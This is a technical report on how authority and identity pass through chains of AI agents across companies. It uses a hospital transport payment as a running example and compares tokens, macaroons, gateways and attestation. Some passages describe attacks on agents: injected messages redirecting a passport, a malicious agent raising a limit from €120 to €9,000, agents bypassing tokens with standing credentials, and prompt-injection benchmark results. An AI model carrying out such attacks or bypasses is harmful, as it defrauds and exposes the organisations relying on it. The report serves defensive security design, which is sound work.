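| Client ID Metadata Documents | Identifies a program by a web address | Working group draft, adopted in 2025 |
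| Transaction tokens | Preserve the user and programs inside one domain | Working group draft, July |
| Cross-domain transaction tokens | Extend these across domains | Individual draft, July |
| AAuth | Gives each agent its own key and adds a person server | Individual draft with no working group, July |
| Actor profile and actor chains | Common rules for the record in `act` | Individual drafts, April and June |

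Identity chaining is the furthest along of the unfinished drafts, and it uses parts that authorization servers may already support. A hospital could start using it now with a transport firm willing to exchange keys. The drafts that would make the list of agents reliable are at a much earlier stage.

### How Eon passed on the asker's identity

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026), by Rachel Neriya Schifter, describes how Eon, a cloud data company, dealt with the missing identity in working software. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a customer's cloud systems, sales records and support tickets. About twenty specialist agents run inside one service. A few others had to move outside it, and Eon put those behind A2A.

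The assistant's answers depend on who asks. "Active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so an agent that doesn't know who is asking may apply the wrong definition. Schifter found that A2A had no dedicated place for the user's identity. Without such a place, the remote agent would answer under a service's identity.

Eon therefore put the user's identity into the context id, the field that groups related messages and tasks, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent splits the string to get the user and the session. It then reads the data catalogue with that user's own token, so the answer contains only what the user's role permits.

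Schifter says this works because Eon runs both ends. Under version 1.0 of A2A, which Eon had not yet adopted, clients should not supply their own context id unless they know how the server will process it. The third case that led Eon to A2A was a customer that wants to plug in an agent its own team built. Eon will never see that agent's code and can't assume it would split the string the same way.

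A context id is also a poor place to carry an identity. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A does not assign contexts an owner, so any authenticated client that obtains a valid id may join the context and read its history. A user name in the id is only text, with no signature or audience. At Eon, the user's token still limits what the remote agent can read, but a partner that relied on the name alone would have to trust whoever wrote it.

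A2A already lets agents authenticate with OAuth tokens, and such a token could list the nurse as its subject and the booking agent as its actor. Two companies could do this today without changing the message format, but they would have to agree on it first, because neither can tell from the protocol whether the other will supply or check such a token.

### The €340 debit with a complete record

Suppose the hospital, the transport firm and the payment provider all agreed, and the payment system received the token shown above. It would verify the signature, the audience and the expiry time. It would then find that the nurse may approve transport up to €1,000, that the provider's agent may debit up to €5,000, and that the scope is `debit`, so it would pay the €340.

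The hospital would have a much better record than before. It could find the nurse's request and all three agents behind the debit, and see that its own booking agent had started the chain. But the debit would be just as large, because the token identifies everyone who passed the task on but contains no amount, and the rule about earlier actors prevents the payment system from applying the booking agent's limit. Stopping the payment would require a €200 limit among the token's top-level claims that no agent along the way could raise.

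## Authority that shrinks at every hop

A €200 limit protects the hospital only if each agent that passes the task on can lower the limit and none can raise it. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. Let scope(i) be the set of actions that the agent at hop *i* may take for the task. Authority attenuates along the chain if, at every hop,

```
scope(i+1) ⊆ scope(i)
```

The sign ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second, so the next agent receives the same authority or less. A list of permitted tools can lose entries but not gain them. A spending cap can fall, because any debit of at most €180 is also a debit of at most €200, and an expiry time can move earlier. A list of conditions can only grow, since each extra condition rules out some actions.

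If every receiving agent used only the authority that came with the request, the maximum cost of one trip would stay at €200 instead of rising to the €5,000 calculated earlier.

The rule compares one hop with the next and does not limit the total. Surapani and colleagues describe delegation in a well-formed system as "monotonically attenuating", meaning that authority only shrinks, but they add that agents may split work among several others and merge it again. If the booking agent gave two transport firms €200 each, both hand-overs would satisfy the rule and the hospital could pay €400, so somebody still has to keep a running total.

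With token exchange, only an authorization server can narrow a token, because only the server can sign the new one. Other designs let whoever holds a token narrow it without contacting anyone.

### A chain of keyed hashes

The best-known design of this kind is the macaroon, which *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed for cloud services. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a key and a message and returns a short, random-looking value. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but nobody else can produce the right value for a new message or use the value to work out the key.

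Suppose the provider's payment system issues the hospital a macaroon for debits to its transport account for one trip. The payment system creates an identifier for the macaroon and computes the HMAC of that identifier under a root key *K* that it keeps secret. The result is the macaroon's first signature. To add a restriction, which the paper calls a caveat, a holder computes the HMAC of the restriction's text with the current signature as the key. This HMAC replaces the old signature.

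The hospital adds a cap of €200 and gives the macaroon to its booking agent. The agent has already spent €20 on a porter for this trip, so it adds a cap of €180 and a condition that the macaroon works only once. It then sends the macaroon to the transport firm's agent. The signatures are:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 7041")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount ≤ 200")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ 180")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "one use")
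```

The firm's agent receives the identifier, the three caveats as readable text, and the last signature, *s3*. It never receives *K*, *s0*, *s1* or *s2*. When somebody presents the macaroon, the payment system recomputes the chain from *K* over the presented text and compares the result with the signature. It then checks every caveat against the request.

To remove the "one use" caveat, the firm's agent would need *s2*, the key for the last step, and nobody can work out an HMAC key from its result. If the agent changed 180 to 400 in the text, the payment system would compute a different final value and refuse the macaroon. The agent can add a caveat of "amount ≤ 400", because *s3* serves as the key for the next step, but the lower caps still apply because every caveat must hold. Caveats can only remove permitted actions, so the subset rule holds however many agents add them.

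Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be a caveat that requires proof from another service. The hospital could add one that requires its own sign-in service to confirm that the nurse's request is still active. The caveat would contain a new key, encrypted once for the sign-in service and once for the payment system, which can decrypt its copy as it recomputes the chain. The provider's agent would ask the sign-in service for a second macaroon, signed with that key, and present both macaroons to the payment system. The payment system could check the proof without any previous relationship with the sign-in service. The proof can expire within minutes, after which the agent needs another.

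The macaroons paper reports that computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, a common public-key method, took 458. According to the paper, macaroons have no real advantage over older certificate systems such as SPKI/SDSI except efficiency and ease of adoption. They are bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it unless a caveat ties it to something the thief lacks, such as a network address.

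### The €340 debit with a €180 cap

The transport firm's agent passes the macaroon to the payment provider's agent, which presents it to the payment system. The table compares the €340 debit with the case from the start of the report, in which the firm splits the fare into two €170 debits.

| Check by the payment system | One debit of €340 | First debit of €170 | Second debit of €170 |
|---|---|---|---|
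| Signature, recomputed from *K* | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Amount ≤ 200 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Amount ≤ 180 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| One use | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Result | Refused | Paid | Refused |

The payment system refuses the €340 charge without any information about the nurse, the ward or the reason for the journey. The transport firm's agent can also read the caveats before it books a vehicle, see that €340 is above the cap, and ask the hospital what to do. The cap holds only if the payment system requires a macaroon, because an agent that still held the standing €5,000 right could otherwise pay without one.

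HMAC alone cannot enforce the "one use" caveat, so the payment system has to record the identifier when it pays and check for it at the next request. The caveats also don't limit total spending on the trip, because the booking agent still has its own copy with a cap of €200 and no limit on uses. To hold the trip to €200, the payment system would have to add up all debits under the same identifier.

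The transport firm also cannot tell whether a macaroon is genuine. Checking one requires the root key, which the payment system cannot share because anyone who has it can change the caveats. The firm can read "amount ≤ 180", but it has to ask the payment system to check the macaroon first or risk sending a vehicle that nobody will pay for.

### Tokens that anyone can check

Public-key signatures remove this drawback, because the public key that checks a signature cannot produce one. Birgisson and colleagues outline how a macaroon could work this way. Each holder creates a new pair of keys, signs a statement that gives the new public key part of the holder's authority, and hands the new private key to the next holder. Anyone who knows the first public key can verify the statements in order. Biscuit, an open token format, uses public-key signatures in a similar way. Its tokens are append-only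 series of signed blocks, with restrictions written in Datalog, a small logic language.

Biscuit doesn't specify how a company finds another company's keys or where the token goes in an A2A message. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines the Agent Identity Protocol, which specifies both. The protocol's main format, which Prakash calls an invocation-bound capability token, is a Biscuit token that combines identity, limited authority and a record of the work. A capability token carries the right to do something within stated limits, so a service can decide from the token itself whether to allow a request. For single calls, the protocol also has a shorter format based on ordinary signed web tokens.

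Whoever starts the work signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and how many further delegations are allowed. Each agent that delegates adds a block with the next agent's identity, the narrower limits and a reason for the hand-over. When the work is done, the last agent may add a block with its result and cost. In Prakash's example, a company's main agent starts with all tools and $5.00. It gives a research agent the search and browsing tools and $0.50, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper only the search tool and $0.10. The helper reports that it spent $0.03.

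The hospital's token for the wheelchair journey could contain these blocks:

```
Block 0   signed by: the hospital
          debit, transport account, at most €200, two delegations
Block 1   signed by: the booking agent
          to: the transport firm's agent
          debit, transport account, at most €180
          reason: "wheelchair journey 7041"
Block 2   signed by: the transport firm's agent
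          to: the payment provider's agent
          debit, transport account, at most €180
          reason: "fare for journey 7041"
```

Before it sends a vehicle, the transport firm can check blocks 0 and 1 using the public key that the hospital publishes on its own web domain. The payment system receives the hospital's own signature along with the firm's, which the chained grants in the previous section did not provide. If the firm's agent wrote €400 into block 2, the payment system would reject the token because that amount exceeds the limit in the parent block.

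Prakash describes this subset rule as cryptographically enforced, which is only partly accurate. The signatures show who added each block and that nobody has changed it. The software that checks the token compares the blocks, and the paper assumes that this software is correct and honest.

Prakash states that the budget is only a ceiling in each token. The check at call time confirms that the declared budget isn't negative, but it doesn't add up what the agent has spent. The token also doesn't prevent somebody from presenting it again before it expires, normally within an hour. To stop the €340 debit and a second €170 debit, the payment system would therefore have to compare each amount with the cap and keep a record of used tokens, much as it would with a macaroon.

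The protocol's overhead is small. Each extra block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond. In a test with two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash also made 600 attempts to misuse tokens, 100 of each of six types, and the software rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the types but missed delegation beyond the allowed depth and delegation without a reason. They had no field for depth or reason, so this result reflects the design more than it measures security. All tests ran on one machine, and Prakash lists A2A tasks between real companies as future work.

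Neither a macaroon nor a Biscuit token can correct a limit that was too generous at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares Prakash's protocol with CAPMAS, a system that matches permissions to the meaning of a task and then narrows them with macaroons. Zhou and Zhang note that a model may choose the first scope, while the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding it. If the model at the hospital wrote €2,000 instead of €200, every later block could be valid and the €340 would still go through.

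### A limit raised from €120 to €9,000

Who held which key mattered a great deal in an experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a fictional insurance claim handled by four agents that communicate over A2A. A client agent starts the claim. A patient agent writes the authorisation, which sets the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance cover, treatment and permitted action. A hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides it. The patient data were synthetic and the route between the agents was fixed.

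Donno and colleagues ran the same claim in four configurations, each of which adds a protection to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the immediate caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorisation, which travels along the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
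| C3 | A new signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The full configuration had a median processing time of 5.11 milliseconds and a message size of 3.87 kB. One run in twenty took more than 13.2 milliseconds. These times exclude the network, but even a total a few times longer would be small compared with the seconds a language model takes to answer.

The C2 evidence contains a hash of the authorisation, the path of agents, an expiry time and a number that the receiver accepts only once. An HMAC protects all of it, and every component that creates or checks the evidence shares the same key. Valid evidence does not identify the agent sending the current request, so C3 requires each agent to sign its requests with its own private key.

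The system rejected 14 of the 15 adversarial conditions in the experiment. The conditions included a false sender, altered message text, changes to each field of the authorisation, an unexpected agent on the path, a different destination, repeated requests and expired evidence. Five of the conditions ran 100 times each and failed every time, while none of the 400 normal runs failed. The researchers caution that repeating the same deterministic test does not estimate how often the system would catch other attacks.

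In the remaining condition, the test widened the scope that the patient agent had passed to the hospital agent by adding permission to approve a reimbursement, and the system accepted the change. The path check compares the agents with the expected sequence and confirms the final destination, but it never compares one scope with the next, so a valid path does not imply scope(i+1) ⊆ scope(i). The test ran on the path check in isolation, and an outsider without the HMAC key could not have made the same change in a complete request.

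A participant with the key could do much more. In a separate experiment, a malicious hospital agent legitimately held its own signing key and the shared HMAC key. It raised the authorised limit from €120 to €9,000 and produced evidence for the new figure. The request passed every check, including those of the insurance application.

The HMAC worked correctly, but it shows only that someone with the key produced the evidence. The same key creates and checks an HMAC, so every agent that could check the patient's limit could also issue a new one. Comparing scopes along the path would not have helped, since the hospital agent could have rewritten the patient's original scope as well as its own.

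A macaroon would have prevented this if only the insurer held the root key. The hospital agent would have received the latest signature, which would have let it add caveats but not recover earlier signatures. Adding "amount ≤ 9,000" would have had no effect, because "amount ≤ 120" would still have been in the chain. If the agents had all shared the root key, the hospital agent could have rebuilt the chain with any limit. The insurer would also have had to issue the macaroon, although the authority in this workflow comes from the patient.

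A signature from the patient agent fits the workflow better. The patient agent would sign the authorisation with its private key, and the insurer would check it with the public key. The hospital agent could read and forward the limit but could not sign a different one in the patient's name. This signature alone would not control how later agents narrow their own authority, so Donno and colleagues also suggest signed statements at every hop or tokens that holders can only restrict. They note that these designs need more credentials, key management or policy enforcement.

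### A record of human delegation

*HDP* (2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which focuses on where authority comes from. Its token ties a person's authorisation to a list of the agents that handled the work afterwards. Agents can add to the list but not rewrite it, and a service can verify the token without contacting a central server.

This would give the hospital better evidence than nested `act` claims, which require the payment system to trust the issuing server's account of who acted. It would show that the authorisation came from the nurse and connect it to the later hand-overs, but not necessarily that each hand-over was narrower than the last. Donno and colleagues record in their comparison of delegation systems that HDP verifies the origin and supports several hops but leaves attenuation to the application. The payment system would need its own rule to refuse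 the €340, and that rule could use limits in the token only if the companies had agreed what those limits meant.

Few systems have even the more basic protections. *HDP* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

### Combining scopes in the Agentic Principal Chain

A token that narrows each permission can still leave a dangerous combination in place. For example, an agent that may read a patient's record and send messages outside the hospital can disclose a diagnosis through requests that are each allowed on their own. Muruaga (2026), an independent researcher, addresses this in *Bounded Agents* with the Agentic Principal Chain, a model in which a gateway outside the language model tracks the authority, budgets and past actions of a whole session.

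A scope in this model has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action, *D* the permitted classes of data, and *X* the forbidden combinations of actions. At each hop, the gateway combines the delegating agent's scope with the one that the receiving agent's role allows:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The sign ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets, while ∪ joins them as before. Combining scopes therefore never adds resources, actions or data classes, and never removes a forbidden combination. The gateway can combine the scopes in any order, or apply the same scope twice, without changing the result.

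Suppose the hospital and the transport firm both used this model:

| Part of the scope | Booking agent | Transport agent's role | After combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Patient's record, trip 7041, transport account | Trip 7041, transport account, vehicle list | Trip 7041, transport account |
| Actions | Read record, send message, debit | Reserve vehicle, send message, debit | Send message, debit |
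| Data classes | Address, mobility needs, diagnosis | Address, mobility needs, driver details | Address, mobility needs |
| Forbidden combinations | Read record with send message | Change account details with debit | Both |

The transport agent loses access to the diagnosis even if the task doesn't mention it. But it also loses the right to reserve a vehicle, which is what the hospital contacted it to do. The rule works when the person who starts the session has all the authority the work needs, as an employee might inside one company. Between companies, the rule should apply to the hospital's money and data, while the transport firm keeps its own rights over its vehicles. The two companies would also have to use the same names for actions and resources, or the intersection would be empty.

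Alongside the scope, the model sets six ceilings:

- the number of delegations
- the total potential damage
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the extent to which an agent may combine different domains
- the computing cost

An agent can't change them, and they can only fall from one hop to the next.

### Why the damage cannot grow

Muruaga proves that the greatest damage an agent could do never increases along a chain. The infrastructure gives each resource *r* a damage value, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. Each agent *i* has a ceiling on total damage, and the gateway keeps count of how much of it the session has already used. The agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and its damage value fits into what remains:

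```
BR(i) = R(i) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i) }
```

The theorem states that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i−1) for every agent after the first. The proof takes one hop and repeats the same argument for the rest:

1. The combining rule makes R(i) a subset of R(i−1).
2. The receiving agent's ceiling is no higher than the delegating agent's.
3. The receiving agent starts with everything that the session has already used, so used(i) is at least used(i−1).
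4. The remaining budget is therefore no larger than before, and every resource that fits into it also fitted into the previous one.
5. Both sets in the formula have shrunk or stayed the same, so their overlap has too.

For example, suppose trip 7041 has a value of 0.2 and the transport account has a value of 0.6. If the booking agent has a ceiling of 0.8 and the session has used 0.1, the agent has 0.7 left and can reach either one. If the transport agent has a ceiling of 0.6 and inherits the 0.1, it has 0.5 left and can reach the trip but not the account.

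Step 3 is essential because if each new agent started with an unused budget, an agent could regain what it had used by delegating. Under the theorem, the reachable damage can stay the same at every hop. The theorem also covers only one chain at a time, so two transport agents that each inherited the same remaining 0.5 could use 1.0 between them unless the gateway kept one count for both.

A second theorem covers forbidden combinations of actions. If every prohibited outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, and the gateway checks actions one at a time, no sequence of allowed actions can lead to a prohibited outcome, because the gateway refuses whichever action in the pair comes second. This guarantee depends on people writing a complete list of pairs. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences for outcomes that need three or more steps.

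None of the six ceilings limits an amount of money. A debit of €340 is the same type of action on the same account as a debit of €180, and Muruaga leaves checking individual inputs to other mechanisms. The hospital could define debits above €200 as a separate type of action and exclude that type from the scope, or combine the model with a token that carries a cap.

### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the model on three public collections of attacks, called InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo. For the first two, software checked whether the rules would block a harmful call. No language model decided whether to make the call, so every attack succeeds by definition when there are no rules. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the harmful call after an agent's first proper tool call, as if an attacker had taken over the language model.

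| Test | Attacks that succeed without the rules | Attacks that succeed with them |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
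| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rules do well against attacks that need a combination of actions, as the theorem predicts. The direct-harm attacks that get through are single actions within the agent's scope, as is the €340 debit. The results depend heavily on the list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, successful data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

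The protection also stops some legitimate work. Muruaga measured how often agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task in four AgentDojo settings, while attack text was present:

| Setting | No rules | All rules enforced | All rules, with simulated human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
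| Slack messages | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all 949 task-attack pairs, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points with the rules fully enforced, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval. Completion fell most in banking under full enforcement, which is discouraging for the hospital's payments. Delay is much less of a concern, since 99% of the gateway's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop.

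These figures probably favour the model. Muruaga wrote separate rules for each setting and corrected faulty code and unworkable policies before the final runs, so the rules had already been refined on the tests. A real deployment would face tasks that the author of the rules had not seen. Muruaga reports no production data and acknowledges that an attacker can avoid the forbidden pairs by spreading the steps of an attack over several sessions.

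The evidence about delegation itself is more limited. Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and the software gave the expected answer in all of them. These results show that the code follows the rules in the paper. None of the scenarios involves companies with separate gateways, and the model relies on one trusted infrastructure to hold the session's state.

### Authority for one task

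The tokens described so far could be valid for any number of tasks until they expire. AGNTCY distinguishes the standing authority of an agent, which its own policy system already controls, from authority that an approver grants for one task and that ends with the task. It sketches an object for the second kind. Adapted to the payment provider's agent, the main fields would be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.hospital.example",
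  "sub": "nurse-218@hospital.example",
  "exp": 1791363660,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-agent's-key" },
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.provider.example" },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "payment-task-83", "contextId": "journey-7041" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "agentic_task",
      "actions": ["debit"],
      "locations": ["https://payments.example"],
      "datatypes": ["account:hospital-transport"]
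    }
  ]
}
```

The first three fields work as in the previous section's tokens, as does `act`, which is shortened here to one agent. The `cnf` field ties the object to the agent's private key, as in DPoP. The `a2a` field ties it to one task, and the last field lists the permitted action, the service and the account. A service could check all of these without interpreting any text. The nurse's original request would help a person decide whether to approve, but AGNTCY points out that a service cannot check a call against a goal written in prose.

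AGNTCY does not issue such objects yet, and says that the format and the rules for validating it still need to be defined. A2A deliberately leaves those questions open. When an agent pauses a task to request authorisation, the protocol doesn't specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. Agents also may not assume that a credential from one such pause covers later messages in the same task, so the format needs a rule about reuse as well as an expiry time.

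The sketch doesn't specify an amount either, so the object above would permit the €340. The OAuth standard behind `authorization_details` allows extra fields, and the companies could agree on one for a €200 cap. One of AGNTCY's stated aims is for constraints to narrow at every hop, but the example has no rule for narrowing them. Because the issuer signs the whole object, an agent would need a new object from the issuer to pass on less authority, unless the format adopted appendable blocks like those in a Biscuit token.

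Binding the object to a task also causes a problem in a longer chain. The payment has its own task id, which the hospital may never receive, and without it the hospital couldn't approve an object for the payment task. It could approve one for the journey task, but then the payment system would need proof that the two tasks belong together.

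## Enforcement in a domain the delegating side does not run

A narrowed token limits an action only if the service that carries it out requires that token. The payment provider's agent may have received a token that caps the wheelchair fare at €180, but it also holds the provider's standing right to debit up to €5,000 from the hospital's account. If the payment system accepts either credential, the agent can leave the token out of its request and debit €340.

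The difference comes down to whether the payment system joins the two permissions or takes their overlap:

```
either credential is enough:   allowed = standing ∪ token = debits up to €5,000
both credentials must agree:   allowed = standing ∩ token = debits up to €180
```

Any debit within the €180 limit is also within the €5,000 limit, so in the first case the token doesn't change which debits are allowed. This can matter even when nobody is dishonest, because a developer at the provider may have written the agent's program to retry with the standing credential whenever a token fails, so that customers' payments go through.

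The hospital granted the debit right, so it can withdraw it or insist that the payment system also require a token. Applying the token requirement to a whole account is safer than applying it only to journey fares, because an agent could enter the €340 as some other kind of charge. The hospital could keep a transport account from which every debit needs a token, and pay its monthly invoices from another account that the provider cannot debit. It has no such control over the transport firm's dispatch system or the firm's messages to its drivers.

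### A check at the final service

The check closest to the money sits in the payment system. For the wheelchair fare, it would work like this:

1. The provider's agent requests a debit of €340 and attaches the token.
2. The payment system checks the signatures, the audience and the expiry time, and confirms that the agent holds the matching private key.
3. It compares the amount with the €180 cap and refuses.
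4. If the amount had been under the cap, it would have applied its own current policy, for example whether the hospital had closed the account since it issued the token.
5. It would then have recorded the token as used and made the payment.

The fourth step is necessary because a valid token shows only what its issuer allowed at the time. AGNTCY includes the same step in a worked example. An engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow, and a specialist agent further down the chain proposes restarting the payment service. The engineer approves. Before restarting the service, the server independently validates the approval and re-checks policy. AGNTCY lists this server-side check among the steps that work with existing software, but the approval object doesn't exist yet, so for now a server could re-check only its standing rules.

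The hospital has to trust the payment system but not the transport firm or any of the agents, which is about as little trust as a chain across companies can require. The most likely failure is the one described above, where a service also accepts some other credential.

Coverage is the other weakness. A single journey may involve a dispatch system, a messaging service and a payment system, and each would have to demand tokens and interpret their limits. Surapani and colleagues consider this arrangement the closest to complete mediation, but they note that agents, identity providers, gateways and servers would all have to follow common standards. They also note that placing a check near the resource instead of near the model makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with much less information about the task. A detailed token can supply some of that information. The payment system can enforce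 a cap in the token, but it can't judge whether the patient needed a wheelchair vehicle.

### A check at the receiving organisation's gateway

The transport firm can put a tool gateway between its own agent and its own tools. AGNTCY's policy system, which it calls task-based access control, is one way to write the rules. An administrator attaches policies to the agent, and the firm's rules might look like this:

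| Tools | Action | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| `search_vehicles`, `reserve_vehicle` | Allow | No |
| `request_payment` | Allow | Yes |
| `change_bank_details` | Deny | |

The system applies the rules at each call, not when the agent receives its token, so a change can take effect on the next call. If the firm found a problem with its agent, it could deny payments immediately, without waiting for a token to expire.

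Despite its name, the system does not yet limit an agent to one task. Its policies are attached to the agent, and the "Tasks" field in each rule contains tool names, so the firm's agent has the same permissions whether it works for the hospital or for another customer. Ordinary cloud permission systems have a similar gap. According to Surapani and colleagues, those from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can control which categories of tools or services an agent may use, but they don't record which user's task justifies a particular call.

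In the €340 journey, the firm's gateway would confirm that `request_payment` is an allowed tool and send the call to an employee for approval. The employee would see a fare for a vehicle the firm had reserved. The hospital's €200 limit would apply only if someone at the firm had added it to the firm's rules. The gateway exists mainly to protect the firm from its own agent, and the firm, which earns the fare, has little reason to add the limit unprompted.

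Surapani and colleagues set four conditions for calls between agents in different organisations:

- every request carries a verifiable caller identity and an intended audience
- the delegating side narrows the scope at each hop and does not simply copy it
- the receiving agent enforces its own policy before it accepts a task and again before it uses a tool
- an auditor can link the records afterwards without learning more than necessary

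A gateway at the firm helps with the third condition, but the hospital cannot observe from outside whether the gateway exists, which rules it contains, or whether the agent can reach its tools another way. The hospital has to trust the firm's account or ask for technical evidence.

### A receiving agent that has to call back

The hospital could instead withhold its account credentials from the transport firm's agent, so that the agent must request every payment through the hospital's gateway. A2A does not define such a callback, but the companies could build one from existing parts. The hospital would offer an MCP server with a single tool, `pay_fare`, which outside agents could reach only through the gateway.

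1. The booking agent sends the task, together with a short-lived token that only the hospital's gateway accepts.
2. The firm's agent searches for a vehicle and reserves one with the firm's own credentials.
3. It calls `pay_fare` with the trip number 7041 and the amount 340.
4. The gateway adds the amount to the trip's total, finds that the total exceeds €200, and returns an error.
5. The firm's agent looks for a cheaper vehicle, or pauses the task and asks the hospital what to do.

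The payment is again an ordinary tool call, with a named operation and a labelled price, so the hospital's existing rule works. The result would be the same if the firm used another company's agent to make the call. This works only if the payment provider accepts debit instructions for the hospital's account from the hospital alone. If it still accepts requests from the firm, the firm's agent can bypass the callback just as it could bypass the token.

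A callback moves some of the risk to the firm, which might send a vehicle and then have the hospital's gateway reject the payment. To avoid this, the firm would have to reserve, collect the money, and dispatch the vehicle, in that order. The hospital has to open its gateway to outside callers and keep it running, since an outage would stop payments to every partner.

The method protects only what the hospital can hold back. Once a partner's agent gets the patient's address through the gateway, the hospital can no longer withhold it from the partner. The partner could also pay a second taxi company from its own funds and send the hospital a €340 invoice. The hospital would then at least decide whether to pay, and an unpaid invoice is much easier to dispute than a completed debit.

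Ciliberto and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the receiving agent itself moves into a controlled environment. In their example of the family and the travel agency, the agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, which holds the family's passport and a €300 deposit from the start. The agent downloads a message asking for the passport to be sent to an unapproved address. The Airlock refuses the call because of the address, without needing to recognise the message as an attack. The agent can ask for the passport to be sent somewhere but never receives its contents, so it cannot leak them by another route.

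The deposit also addresses the worry about non-payment. The Airlock releases the money to the agency, without needing the family's approval, once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

For this, the transport firm would have to let its agent work in a sandbox, perhaps one hosted by another company, and the contract would have to provide tools for the firm's dispatch system. The paper also develops the design for one agent under one contract, so it doesn't cover a firm whose agent then engages the payment provider's agent.

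### A shared intermediary

Two companies that don't want to depend on each other's gateways can appoint a third party to run a shared one, and anyone may host an Airlock for this purpose. A gateway that handled the tool calls of both the hospital and the transport firm would have both the €200 limit and the €340 price, so it could refuse the payment. Its operator would also learn a lot about the patients, the prices and the firm's suppliers, and a fault in the gateway would affect everyone who used it.

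A registry such as SAGA's receives much less information because the agents' messages don't pass through it, but this also means it can't compare a price with the limit.

A third possibility is a ledger, which BlockA2A uses for A2A agents. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which the agent proves it controls with a private key, so no single company has to issue identities. It records the agents' actions on a blockchain, a shared record that participants keep copies of and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It controls access with smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain and give every participant the same result. Surapani and colleagues add that BlockA2A can revoke permissions in response to events.

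For the wheelchair fare, the hospital would set a €200 limit for trip 7041 in a smart contract. The firm's agent would submit a signed request for €340, the contract would reject it, and the blockchain would record the rejection. The limit would hold only if the payment system checked the blockchain before paying. Otherwise, the system would still accept the provider's standing credential, and the debit would go through despite the recorded rejection.

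Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built BlockA2A on a blockchain but drop it in *InterSAGE*, reporting that it caused delays while transactions completed, charged a fee for each one, and required all participants to share one ledger. They still consider the underlying ideas sound, but their new design has no common ledger. Each agent's actions go into a hash chain on its own machine, signed with a key that the operating system kernel protects. *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves proofs and performance tests to later work.

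According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a blockchain can make identities, permissions and records verifiable across organisations, but it cannot determine whether a tool call is safe. InterSAGE avoids the blockchain's overhead, but the hospital has to rely on the operating system of a machine that the transport firm runs.

### How a machine proves which software it runs

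Remote attestation gives the hospital evidence about such a machine. It usually relies on a security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which contains a private key that should never leave it. If the transport firm's gateway ran on a machine with a TPM, the hospital could check it as follows:

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, and passes the hash to the chip.
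2. The chip combines the hash with the current value of a register: `new value = H(old value, hash)`.
3. The hospital sends a random number, so that the firm cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number.
5. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the value with the one it expects from gateway software that it has approved.

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If someone at the firm had started a modified gateway, the final value would differ from the expected one, and the hospital could refuse to send tasks.

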